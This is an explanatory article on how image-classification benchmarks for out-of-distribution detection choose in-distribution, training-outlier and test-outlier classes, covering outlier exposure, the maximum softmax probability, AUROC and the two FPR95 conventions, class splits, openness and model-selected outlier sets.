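# Choosing inlier and outlier classes when benchmarking out-of-distribution detection with outlier exposure

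## What is being measured, and which sets of images are needed?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs for which none of a machine-learning model's possible answers is correct. For an image classifier, these are pictures that show none of the classes it learned. The usual small example is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on these photographs has one output per class and none for anything else. If a user gives it a photograph of a house number from the Street View House Numbers collection (SVHN), it still returns one of the ten class names, perhaps "ship", possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector adds a score to the name so that the user can tell when to disregard the name.

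In this example, the ten classes are the in-distribution (ID) classes, and the house number is an outlier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, counts an image as ID if its true class is on the classifier's list of labels and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An outlier therefore need not look strange. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a giraffe is an outlier for the CIFAR-10 classifier, while a blurred photograph of a frog is an ID image.

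Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, works on almost the same problem but calls the ID classes "known" classes or the closed set, and the outliers "unknown" or open-set images. According to *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark, the fields differ only in their evaluation protocol. In open-set recognition, researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example by training on six classes of CIFAR-10 and holding back the other four as outliers. In OOD detection, they keep all of CIFAR-10 as ID and take the outliers from other datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the general open-set protocol as training on K of a dataset's N classes and testing on all N. *TriScore* (2026) still reports results on four such splits.

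The fields also differ somewhat in what they score. In both, the classifier should label ID images correctly, but OOD papers mostly report that accuracy as a separate figure. Open-set papers sometimes combine it with detection in the correct classification rate, which counts an ID image only if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports this rate at the threshold where 5% of outliers are accepted, along with the area under the curve of the rate against the share of outliers accepted (the open-set classification rate, OSCR). The division isn't strict, since *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the correct classification rate in an OOD benchmark, while *TriScore* scores its open-set splits on detection alone. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested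 methods from each field in the other's setting and found that performance in the two correlates strongly, so evidence from one field is usually relevant to the other.

Some detectors learn from ID images only. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposes outlier exposure (OE), which also trains the detector on real outliers, in the hope that it will detect other kinds of outliers too. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used small photographs from the web as training outliers and used images of house numbers only for testing.

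### The sets and the conditions between them

A benchmark for ordinary classification needs training images and test images. When a method may learn from outliers, the benchmark needs three more sets, and a careful benchmark also reserves some ID images for choosing settings. The table shows what Zhang and colleagues put in each set when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset. Their sources include ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 of those classes.

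| Set | Purpose | Contents for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ID training images | train the classifier | 50,000 photographs |
| ID validation images | choose settings | 1,000 photographs from the official test set |
| ID test images | compute the reported score | the other 9,000 |
| Training outliers | teach the detector, if the method allows it | 597 ImageNet-1K classes from outside Tiny ImageNet |
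| Validation outliers | choose settings or a checkpoint | 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| Test outliers | compute the reported score | CIFAR-100 (100 further object classes), the rest of Tiny ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 (scenes) |

Two conditions hold these sets apart. Write L for the set of classes in each:

- L(ID) shares no class with L(training outliers), L(validation outliers) or L(test outliers).
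- L(test outliers) shares no class with L(training outliers) or L(validation outliers).

The first condition follows from the definition of an outlier. If cats are an inlier class but photographs of cats also appear among the test outliers, every cat that the detector correctly accepts from the outlier folder counts as a mistake, so the score tends to be too low.

The second condition is needed to support the claim that a detector works on kinds of outliers it was not trained on. A network that trains on house numbers and then flags house numbers has in effect learned them as an eleventh class. Zhang and colleagues require separate classes here to avoid "trivial evaluation". They extend the rule to validation outliers because researchers had often tuned settings, or picked the final model, directly on the test outliers, which makes the results too optimistic. Before that benchmark, Hendrycks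 and colleagues had declined to compare their figures directly with those of two earlier methods because the methods' developers had tuned them separately for each source of test outliers. Both conditions allow training and validation outliers to share classes, although those in the table do not.

In this literature, "disjoint" can mean that two sets have no images in common or that they have no classes in common. ID training and test sets share all their classes but no images, as an ordinary test requires. Test outliers must share neither images nor classes with the other outlier sets. SVHN's training and test parts have no images in common but share all their classes, so a benchmark that used one part as training outliers and the other as test outliers would not meet the class requirement.

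Deleting duplicates is therefore not enough, because other images of the same classes remain. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image from their web photographs that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, but this does not remove other photographs of a CIFAR class such as frogs. Comparing class names catches more of the overlap but leaves some doubtful cases. For example, CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, and it is unclear from the names alone whether the second class is a kind of the first.

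Validation outliers can be synthetic, which avoids using up any real outlier class. Hendrycks and colleagues generated some from pure noise and others by altering ID images: averaging two photographs pixel by pixel, cutting one into 16 patches and shuffling them, adding speckle noise, or inverting the colours. However, an altered image may still belong to an ID class, as a horse with inverted colours arguably does.

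### Semantic shift and covariate shift

*COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes two ways test images can differ from training images. Under semantic shift, the test data contain classes that were absent from training. Under covariate shift, the classes are the same but the images look different because of lighting, style or image quality. The detector should flag only images with semantic shift. Covariate-shifted images of known classes count as in-distribution because the classifier is expected to handle them.

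The STL-10 dataset contains examples of both. Nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, and the tenth is monkey. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, an STL-10 horse is a covariate-shifted ID image and an STL-10 monkey is an outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) therefore drops the monkeys and uses the other nine classes to test how well a classifier generalizes to new photographs.

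The house number combines the two shifts. A digit is a new class, but the picture also comes from a different source, with its own framing and colours, so a detector may flag it for reasons that have little to do with its class. Yang and colleagues report that early OOD benchmarks were criticised for this, because their outliers were often easy to spot from superficial differences between datasets. Benchmarks therefore commonly divide their test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD sets as those that differ from the ID data by semantic shift alone, and far-OOD sets as those that also have a marked covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, and SVHN, MNIST, Textures and Places365 as far.

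To test how far detectors react to changes in appearance rather than class, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ID classes to the ID side of the test, a setting called "full-spectrum". On ImageNet-1K with near-OOD outliers, the simplest detector ranked 76% of ID–outlier pairs in the right order without these images and 61% with them. Most other methods also lost more than ten points. Many detectors therefore seem to flag a familiar object when only its appearance has changed. OE may make a related problem worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that OE improved the detection of most semantic shifts for a ResNet-18, a common small network, but hurt its ability to generalise under covariate shift.

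Some of the damaged photographs used as validation outliers in 2018 look more like ID images than outliers by the full-spectrum standard. They were used only to choose settings, so they did not directly affect the reported scores.

### The maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector, and the baseline in most comparisons, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2017. It is a post-hoc detector because it needs only an already trained classifier.

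For an image x the classifier first computes one number per class, the logits z₁, …, z₁₀. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)),  MSP(x) = the largest p_c(x)

Suppose a photograph of a horse produces the logits 6 for horse, 2 for deer, 1 for dog and 0 for the other seven classes. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 and seven 1s, which sum to 420.5. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 403.4 / 420.5, or 0.96. Now suppose a photograph of a house number produces 2 for ship, 1.5 for truck, 1 for airplane and 0 for the rest. Its MSP is 7.4 / 21.6, or 0.34. A detector that accepts images with an MSP above 0.5 would accept the horse and flag the house number. With ten classes, the MSP is always at least 0.1.

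Ordinary training doesn't train the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes when an image belongs to none of them, so such an image can get a high MSP. If the house number's logit for ship had also been 6, its MSP would have been as high as the horse's. OE addresses this by training the network towards even probabilities on the training outliers.

### AUROC and FPR95

The threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary, and a different one would lead to different mistakes. Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers all thresholds, or FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate.

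AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn ID image gets a higher ID score than a randomly drawn outlier. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced the ImageNet test set NINCO, counts ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance, though many papers report it as a percentage. FPR95, as used here, is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better.

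Here are two imaginary detectors, each scoring five CIFAR-10 photographs and four house numbers.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 |
| Scores of the outliers | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |
| AUROC | 17/20 = 0.85 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Outliers accepted when at least 95% of ID images are accepted | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
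| ID images flagged when at least 95% of outliers are caught | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% |

Five ID images and four outliers make 20 pairs. In detector A, the first four ID images outrank all four house numbers and the last one (0.30) outranks only the house number at 0.20, which gives 16 + 1 = 17 correct pairs. In detector B, the top two ID images outrank all four house numbers and the other three outrank three each, which gives 8 + 9 = 17 correct pairs.

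With only five ID images, a detector can't accept exactly 95% of them, so the FPR95 threshold has to accept all five. (With the 9,000 test images of *OpenOOD v1.5*, it would accept 8,550.) Detector A needs a threshold of 0.30 to include its one badly scored photograph, and at that threshold it also accepts three of the four house numbers. Detector B can use a threshold of 0.75, at which it accepts only one house number.

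The last row of the table reverses the measure. The threshold must catch all the outliers, and the figure is the share of ID images that raise a false alarm. By this measure, A looks much better than B. Both measures are called FPR95 in the literature.

The confusion arises because papers differ on which class they call "positive". Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the false-alarm rate, the share of ID images flagged when 95% of the outliers are caught. *In or Out?* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) instead report the share of outliers accepted when 95% of the ID images are. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without explanation, so they distinguished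 them with the subscripts OOD and ID. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, document the same mismatch and add that some papers don't state their choice.

Even successive versions of one benchmark differ in which class they treat as positive. Yang and colleagues use ID images, whereas Zhang and colleagues use outliers and describe their measure as the false positive rate at a 95% true negative rate. Read literally, that is always 5%, because the two rates add up to 100%, so anyone comparing those figures with others would have to check the code. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the ranking of each pair unchanged.

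The version that fixes the threshold on ID images is preferable in practice because a user has ID images before deployment and can set the threshold from them once. The false-alarm version requires the test outliers themselves to set the threshold, and a new threshold for every outlier dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to that practice and recommend a single threshold chosen on ID images or on separate validation outliers.

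Their own experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers shows why AUROC should not be used alone. ODIN, a post-hoc detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image before taking the MSP, reached an AUROC of 89.9%. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, it accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. When they instead set the threshold using CIFAR-100 as validation outliers, ODIN accepted only 17.0% of the house numbers but rejected 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

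For the same pair of datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues report that OE raises the AUROC of plain MSP from 91.8% to 98.4% and lowers its FPR95 from 28.8% to 4.8%. The 28.8% is the share of CIFAR-10 photographs wrongly flagged, so comparing it with ODIN's 50.9% does not show that plain MSP lets through fewer house numbers.

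## How are the in-distribution classes and the test outlier classes chosen?

The three main ways to choose the classes for a benchmark are to split one dataset's classes into ID and outlier classes, to use one whole dataset as ID and others as outliers, or to select outliers by how closely they resemble the ID classes or how easily a classifier mistakes them for one. The same detector can score very differently depending on the choice. In experiments described below, MSP has an AUROC of 68% on one selection of CIFAR classes and 82% on another. The four methods compared on each selection are within about two points of one another.

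### Splitting one dataset by class

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, set the pattern for class splits in open-set recognition. They were testing a method that trains on GAN-generated outliers, and their procedure for CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. Draw six of the ten classes at random as ID classes and treat the other four as outliers.
2. Train the classifier on the training images of the six ID classes only.
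3. Run the detector on the test images of all ten classes and compute the AUROC.
4. Do this for five random draws and report the average.

They split MNIST and SVHN the same way. For Tiny ImageNet, they used 20 ID classes and 180 outlier classes. Yang and colleagues later included splits of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with these proportions in the first version of *OpenOOD*, and added a split of CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes.

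The main advantage of a class split is that ID images and outliers come from the same collection. They have the same resolution and were gathered by the same people, so a detector can't score well just by detecting a change of source. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider such splits well suited to studying near-OOD detection.

However, the difficulty depends on the draw, and five draws are a small sample of the 210 ways to choose six ID classes from CIFAR-10's ten. The dataset has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and only one draw makes all the animals ID and all the vehicles outliers. In 112 draws, one of cat and dog is ID and the other is an outlier, so the detector has to tell them apart in 32×32-pixel images. Automobile and truck are also separated in 112 draws, and 164 draws (78%) separate at least one of these two pairs.

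In Neal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the AUROC of MSP averaged 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between splits. The averages of their four methods ranged from 67.5% to 69.9%, so the whole range was smaller than the typical effect of a different split. If all four methods ran on the same five splits, a two-point gap could still be real, because they would be compared on the same classes. Comparing across papers is riskier. If two papers tested an identical detector on separate sets of five splits, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, as large as the range across Neal and colleagues' four methods.

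Results varied less on the digit datasets, probably because any two digits differ by about the same amount. The standard deviation for MSP was 1.4 points on SVHN and 0.6 on MNIST.

When a paper publishes its splits, later papers can reuse them instead of drawing their own. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) took its splits from the public code of Miller and colleagues, who developed *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), another open-set method. Image sizes may differ even when the splits are identical. Neal and colleagues shrank the Tiny ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas *Class Anchor Clustering* used them at 64 by 64.

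Neal and colleagues also introduced two variants, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, which take the outliers from CIFAR-100. To avoid overlap, they used only non-animal classes as ID classes and only animals as outliers. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) lists the four ID classes as airplane, automobile, ship and truck. These are all the vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the ID classes are the same in every run. CIFAR+10 draws ten animal classes at random, but the outlier classes in CIFAR+50 are also the same in every run, because CIFAR-100 has exactly 50 animal classes, counting its five classes of people.

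*A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes these variants differently. It lists all ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID and draws the outliers from CIFAR-100 without restricting them to animals. This would put animals in both the ID and outlier classes and make the test considerably harder than the original.

### Openness

Papers often describe the difficulty of a class split with a number called openness, which Scheirer and colleagues proposed in 2013. It compares the number of classes in training with the number in the test:

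openness = 1 − √( 2 × N_train / (N_test + N_target) )

N_train is the number of classes the classifier trains on, N_target is the number it must recognise in the test, and N_test is the total number of classes in the test, including outliers. For the CIFAR-10 split, these are 6, 6 and 10. The fraction is 12/16 = 0.75, its square root is 0.866, and the openness is 0.134, or 13.4%. Without outlier classes, all three numbers would be equal and the openness would be zero.

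Neal and colleagues used a shorter formula, 1 − √(K/M), where K is the number of ID classes and M is the total number of classes. It gives 22.5% for the same split, so openness values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. The table shows openness under both formulas, next to the AUROC that Neal and colleagues measured for MSP.

| Test | ID classes | Outlier classes | Openness (Scheirer) | Openness (Neal) | AUROC of MSP |
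|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 97.8% |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% | 57.7% |

Openness predicts these scores poorly. The first three tests have the same openness, yet their scores differ by 30 points. CIFAR+10 is more open than the CIFAR-10 split, but MSP scores 14 points higher on it, probably because on CIFAR+10 the detector only has to tell vehicles from animals, while most random splits of CIFAR-10 include at least one pair of similar classes where one is ID and the other is an outlier. The comparison is imperfect because CIFAR+10 also has fewer ID classes and its outliers come from a related dataset. CIFAR+50 has the same ID classes as CIFAR+10 and nearly twice the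 openness, but the score is only about one point lower.

AUROC averages over pairs of inlier and outlier examples, so adding forty outlier classes barely changes it if they are about as hard as the first ten. *Class Anchor Clustering* notes that difficulty depends on how visually similar the outliers are to the ID classes, as well as on openness.

Other measures fall as openness rises, but part of the fall can be an artefact. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) trained on 15 classes of CIFAR-100 and increased the number of outlier classes from 15 to 85, which raised openness from 18% to 49%. The accuracy of a plain linear classification layer, measured over the 15 ID classes plus "unknown", dropped rapidly.

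Suppose a classifier labels 90% of ID images correctly and rejects 60% of outliers, whichever classes they come from. With 15 ID classes, 15 outlier classes and equally many images per class, its accuracy is 75%. With 85 outlier classes, it is 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 60% = 64.5%. The accuracy falls even though no image has become harder, because outliers, which the classifier handles worse, now make up more of the test. A method that rejects outliers as reliably as it labels ID images would keep the same accuracy. The curve therefore depends on both the quality of the detector and the composition of the test.

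*Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* reduces this problem in its tests by using one outlier for every in-distribution image. Neal and colleagues used AUROC partly because nobody knows before deployment how common outliers will be.

Class splits also require a new classifier for every split, trained on only part of a dataset, so researchers can't use them to test the many existing classifiers trained on all of ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues add that six ID classes and four outlier classes are too few to represent realistic conditions.

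### Pairing whole datasets

OOD detection benchmarks usually keep the ID dataset whole, which avoids retraining. Researchers take an ordinary classifier, remove any overlap they find between its classes and the outlier datasets, and compute a separate score for each pair of ID and outlier datasets. Examples of such pairs are CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and ImageNet-1K with Textures, a set of 5,640 photographs of surfaces such as brick or grass.

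*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) surveys the datasets used in 63 articles from 2015 to 2021. CIFAR-10 appeared in 87% of them, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in 57% each, and MNIST in 56%. Textures and LSUN, a set of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, served only as outliers. Places365 was the in-distribution dataset in one article and supplied outliers in eleven. Recalcati and colleagues attribute these choices largely to convenience and the wish to compare with earlier results.

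Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern in which outlier datasets are paired with a given ID dataset. Two papers that both report CIFAR-10 results can therefore have few test outliers in common.

The main weakness of whole-dataset pairs is that the inliers and outliers come from different sources. In an extreme case, researchers resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images to match the CIFAR images. The resizing left visible artefacts, so a detector could find the outliers without recognising anything in them. A high score on these resized sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes. Zhang and colleagues exclude them because they make detection trivial, but Sun and Dong list them, along with cropped versions, as the usual outliers for CIFAR-10 when open-set researchers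 test across datasets.

Different datasets may also contain the same things under different names. The simplest check compares class names and removes exact matches. Recalcati and colleagues found that this missed a match between two "shoe shop" classes because one name had an underscore instead of a space, and missed a match for "carrousel" because of a different spelling. In a more difficult example they give, ImageNet-1K has no bedroom class, but its photographs of beds mostly show bedrooms. A scene classifier trained on Places365 can reasonably label such a photograph "bedroom", but under the whole-dataset rule the image is an outlier and accepting it is an error.

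### Tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another

If a method has settings to choose, a single pair of datasets creates another problem. A detector tuned to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN may have adapted to the particular look of SVHN. Alireza Shafaei, Mark Schmidt and James Little proposed a protocol with three datasets in 2018 to prevent this. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, it could run as follows:

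1. Train the classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Use a second dataset, say Textures, as validation outliers, and choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate it from CIFAR-10.
3. Fix these settings and test the detector on new CIFAR-10 images and on a third dataset, say SVHN.
4. Repeat with other combinations and average the results.

One ID dataset and six outlier datasets give 30 pairs of validation and test sets. Under this protocol, Shafaei and his co-authors found that the detectors of the time were much less accurate on realistic images than earlier papers had suggested, and judged them unreliable for practical use.

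Different datasets can contain the same classes. MNIST and SVHN images look very different, but both datasets contain the ten digits, so tuning on one and testing on the other would break the rule against shared classes.

Zhang and colleagues follow that rule, but they sometimes take validation and test outliers from the same dataset. For CIFAR-10, both come from Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, they use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a set of natural photographs, for validation and the remaining 15,869 for testing. Tuning on the same source may slightly raise scores on these test sets. The other test sets, such as SVHN or iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), don't have this problem.

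Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tuned ODIN on their test outliers, which the protocol is meant to prevent. For each of several networks, they tried two temperatures (values that divide the logits) and five sizes of change to the input image on ImageNet-O, their only outlier set, and reported a best AUROC of 82.2%. This figure is probably too optimistic because, as they acknowledge, such tuning assumes access to outliers beforehand.

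### Choosing outlier classes by distance

A benchmark can also control difficulty directly by choosing outlier classes at a known distance from the ID classes. One measure of distance comes from WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns from general to specific, so "dog" is below "animal" and individual breeds are below "dog". Nouns separated by fewer steps are closer in meaning.

Sagar Vaze and his co-authors used this measure to build the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark (2022). They took the additional classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, and ranked them by WordNet distance from the 1,000 ID classes. Close classes form the "hard" outlier set and distant ones the "easy" set. Zhang and colleagues use the hard set, which has about 49,000 images in 980 classes, as near-OOD outliers for ImageNet-1K.

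For narrower subjects, the same benchmark uses attributes instead of WordNet. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has photographs of 200 kinds of bird, labelled with visible traits. According to Sun and Dong, 100 randomly chosen kinds serve as ID classes, and the other 100 are grouped by their similarity to those classes into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard, from least to most similar. A dataset of aircraft is split the same way, with 50 ID classes and groups of 20, 17 and 13. These splits avoid the worst uncertainty of a random draw, because two papers that report results on the hard birds have tested the same classes. Readers can also see how much a score falls as the outliers become more similar to the ID classes.

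WordNet measures the distance between class names, but classes with distant names can have similar images. Recalcati and colleagues showed how much this matters in a benchmark that reversed the usual roles, using Places365 scenes as ID and ImageNet-1K as the source of outliers. They compared several rules for deciding which ImageNet classes really are outliers.

For the automatic version, they linked every class to a WordNet entry and averaged three similarity measures. The simplest is the inverse of the number of steps on the shortest path between two entries. They then tried three cut-offs, called T40, T45 and T50. For the manual version, people checked each ImageNet class and counted it as ID if it appears in Places365 or shows an object typical of one of that dataset's scenes. The number of ImageNet classes excluded from the outlier set varies by a factor of eleven across these rules.

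| Rule | ImageNet-1K classes kept out of the outlier set |
|---|---|
| Class in common with Places365 | 32 (removed) |
| WordNet similarity, T40 | 56 (counted as ID) |
| WordNet similarity, T45 | 90 (counted as ID) |
| WordNet similarity, T50 | 140 (counted as ID) |
| Manual judgement | 356 (counted as ID) |

WordNet and the human judges seem to disagree mostly about objects and the places where people find them. "Bed" is a piece of furniture and "bedroom" is a room, so the two are far apart in WordNet even though a photograph of one usually shows the other. Recalcati and colleagues note that common WordNet measures handle such relations badly. Their scene classifier also made mistakes that could not be predicted from word meanings, such as labelling towers, lighthouses and telescopes as "bank vault", probably because of their round shapes.

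Under the manual rule, the labels depend on whether the classifier's answer would be acceptable rather than on whether the true class is on its list, which makes them easier to fit to what the classifier already does. For instance, the classifier assigned many dogs to "veterinarian office" wherever the photograph was taken. If the labels count dogs as ID because they are typical of that scene, a confident wrong answer raises the score. Recalcati and colleagues concede that some of their labels may reward the network's biases in this way.

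To separate a change of class from a change of source, they also added images from SUN397, another scene dataset. Of its 397 classes, 294 are also in Places365. They scored each class from 0 (the same label as a Places365 class) to 3 (unrelated). Depending on how strict the boundary is, 78 or 46 of the SUN397 classes are outliers. A detector that responds only to whether a photograph comes from Places365 would wrongly reject the many SUN397 images that count as ID. Most of the detectors they tested did well when the outliers were house numbers but poorly on these mixed sets, and the ranking of the methods also changed.

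Researchers don't agree on which kind of distance a benchmark should use. In *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor and colleagues (2023) criticise an earlier ImageNet protocol because it separates outliers by visual similarity and ignores meaning. One advantage of distance in meaning is that researchers can determine it before running any model. Visual distance probably better predicts which classes a network will confuse, but measuring it usually requires a network.

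### Choosing outliers with a model

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They ran a ResNet-50 on photographs from ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K and kept images that it assigned to one of the 1,000 ID classes with high confidence. The finished set contains 2,000 images. This method finds difficult outliers efficiently, but it also biases the test.

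For example, suppose classifiers A and B each accept 100 out of 1,000 outliers as ID, and 40 of these images are accepted by both. They are equally good on the full pool. If a researcher makes a test set of the 100 images that A accepts, A gets all of them wrong and B only 40, so B appears far better. A test set made from B's mistakes would reverse the ranking.

This puts a ResNet-50 with MSP at a disadvantage on ImageNet-O against any network with different weaknesses. The bias can also affect comparisons between detectors on the same network, because selecting images by softmax confidence works against a detector that relies on it. Srivastava and colleagues found that ODIN did better than plain MSP on ImageNet-O. Some of that gain could come from how the images were selected, and some from tuning ODIN on them, so the result doesn't establish that ODIN is better on outliers in general. A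 low score on ImageNet-O also doesn't measure how often a detector will fail in practice, since the set leaves out easy images by design. The first version of *OpenOOD* included ImageNet-O in its ImageNet benchmark, but version 1.5 doesn't use it as a test set.

Ido Galil, Mohammed Dabbah and Ran El-Yaniv (2023) address the unfairness between models by selecting outliers separately for each one. Their framework takes a classifier and a confidence score, computes the average confidence for every available outlier class in ImageNet-21K, sorts the classes from easy to hard for that classifier, and forms test sets of increasing difficulty. They applied it to 525 pretrained ImageNet-1K classifiers. In the example above, A and B would each be tested on the images that fool that model, so neither would gain from being different.

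The drawback is that the classifiers are no longer tested on the same outliers. At a given level of difficulty, one network may be tested on musical instruments and another on fungi. The results are useful for learning things such as how badly each network does on its own worst classes, but less so for someone who already knows which outliers to expect and wants the best detector for them.

### Near and far groups

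*OpenOOD* uses both approaches to divide outliers into near-OOD and far-OOD groups, depending on the ID dataset. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues group the outliers by content, so other datasets of objects count as near because the ID images also show objects. The same outlier dataset can be near or far depending on the ID classes. In the first version of the benchmark, Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, was near for MNIST, whose images have a similar style, but far for CIFAR-10.

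Outliers that are close in content to the in-distribution (ID) classes aren't always harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, MSP reaches an average AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found it too difficult to group the outlier sets by content, because the 1,000 classes already cover so many subjects. They instead grouped the sets by how difficult they had been to detect in their own experiments. They then report that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection, which on ImageNet-1K is partly a result of this grouping.

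The observed difficulty also depends on the detector. The table compares MSP with MDS, a post-hoc detector that measures how far an image's features are from the average features of each ID class. The figures are AUROCs for ImageNet-1K from Zhang and colleagues. Those for NINCO, a set of hand-checked outliers, are derived from their averages for the near group.

| Outlier set | Group | MSP | MDS |
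|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 72.1% | 48.5% |
| NINCO | near | 80.0% | 62.4% |
| iNaturalist | far | 88.4% | 63.7% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 84.9% | 69.3% |
| Textures | far | 82.4% | 89.8% |

Textures is the hardest far set for MSP and the easiest for MDS. For MDS, iNaturalist is almost as hard as NINCO, although the two are in different groups. The scores for individual datasets are more informative than the group averages, because the MDS average of 74.3% on the far group does not represent any of its three sets well.

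The grouping has also changed between versions. For ImageNet-1K, Yang and colleagues labeled only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O into that group after adding harder near-OOD sets. Far-OOD averages from 2022 and 2023 therefore cover different outliers, even when the ID dataset and the detector are the same.

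## Which outliers may a method train on?

A detector that learns from outliers needs a varied set of them, because its users can't know in advance what inputs it will receive. The set should also contain no ID class and no class that appears among the test outliers. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a more varied collection of photographs is more likely to include frogs, trucks and the classes in the test outliers.

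### What the 2018 filters leave in

Hendrycks and colleagues took their training outliers from two large collections. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs from the web. Those images were too small for classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet or Places365, so for these they used ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes (also called ImageNet-21K). They removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K.

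The purpose was to keep training outliers separate from test outliers. CIFAR-100 images served as test outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier and vice versa, and ImageNet-1K images served as test outliers for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers. However, removing particular images still leaves other photographs of the same classes in the training outliers.

For CIFAR, there are probably many of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images. Together they have 120,000 photographs, so the filter removes only about 0.15% of Tiny Images.

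The leftover images can distort a score in either direction, depending on what they show:

- If they show an ID class such as frogs, the network learns to recognise frogs from its labelled photographs while also learning, from the outliers, to spread its probabilities evenly when it sees one. It becomes less confident about real ID frogs, so the score tends to be too low.
- If they show a test outlier class such as the apples in CIFAR-100, the detector has already practised on apples before the test. The score is then too high as a measure of how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of outliers.

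Suppose one in a thousand of the remaining Tiny Images shows a frog. Hendrycks and colleagues often used about 1% of the collection, or 800,000 images, which would include 800 images of frogs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labelled frog images for training, so the network would probably still learn to recognise frogs, but with lower confidence.

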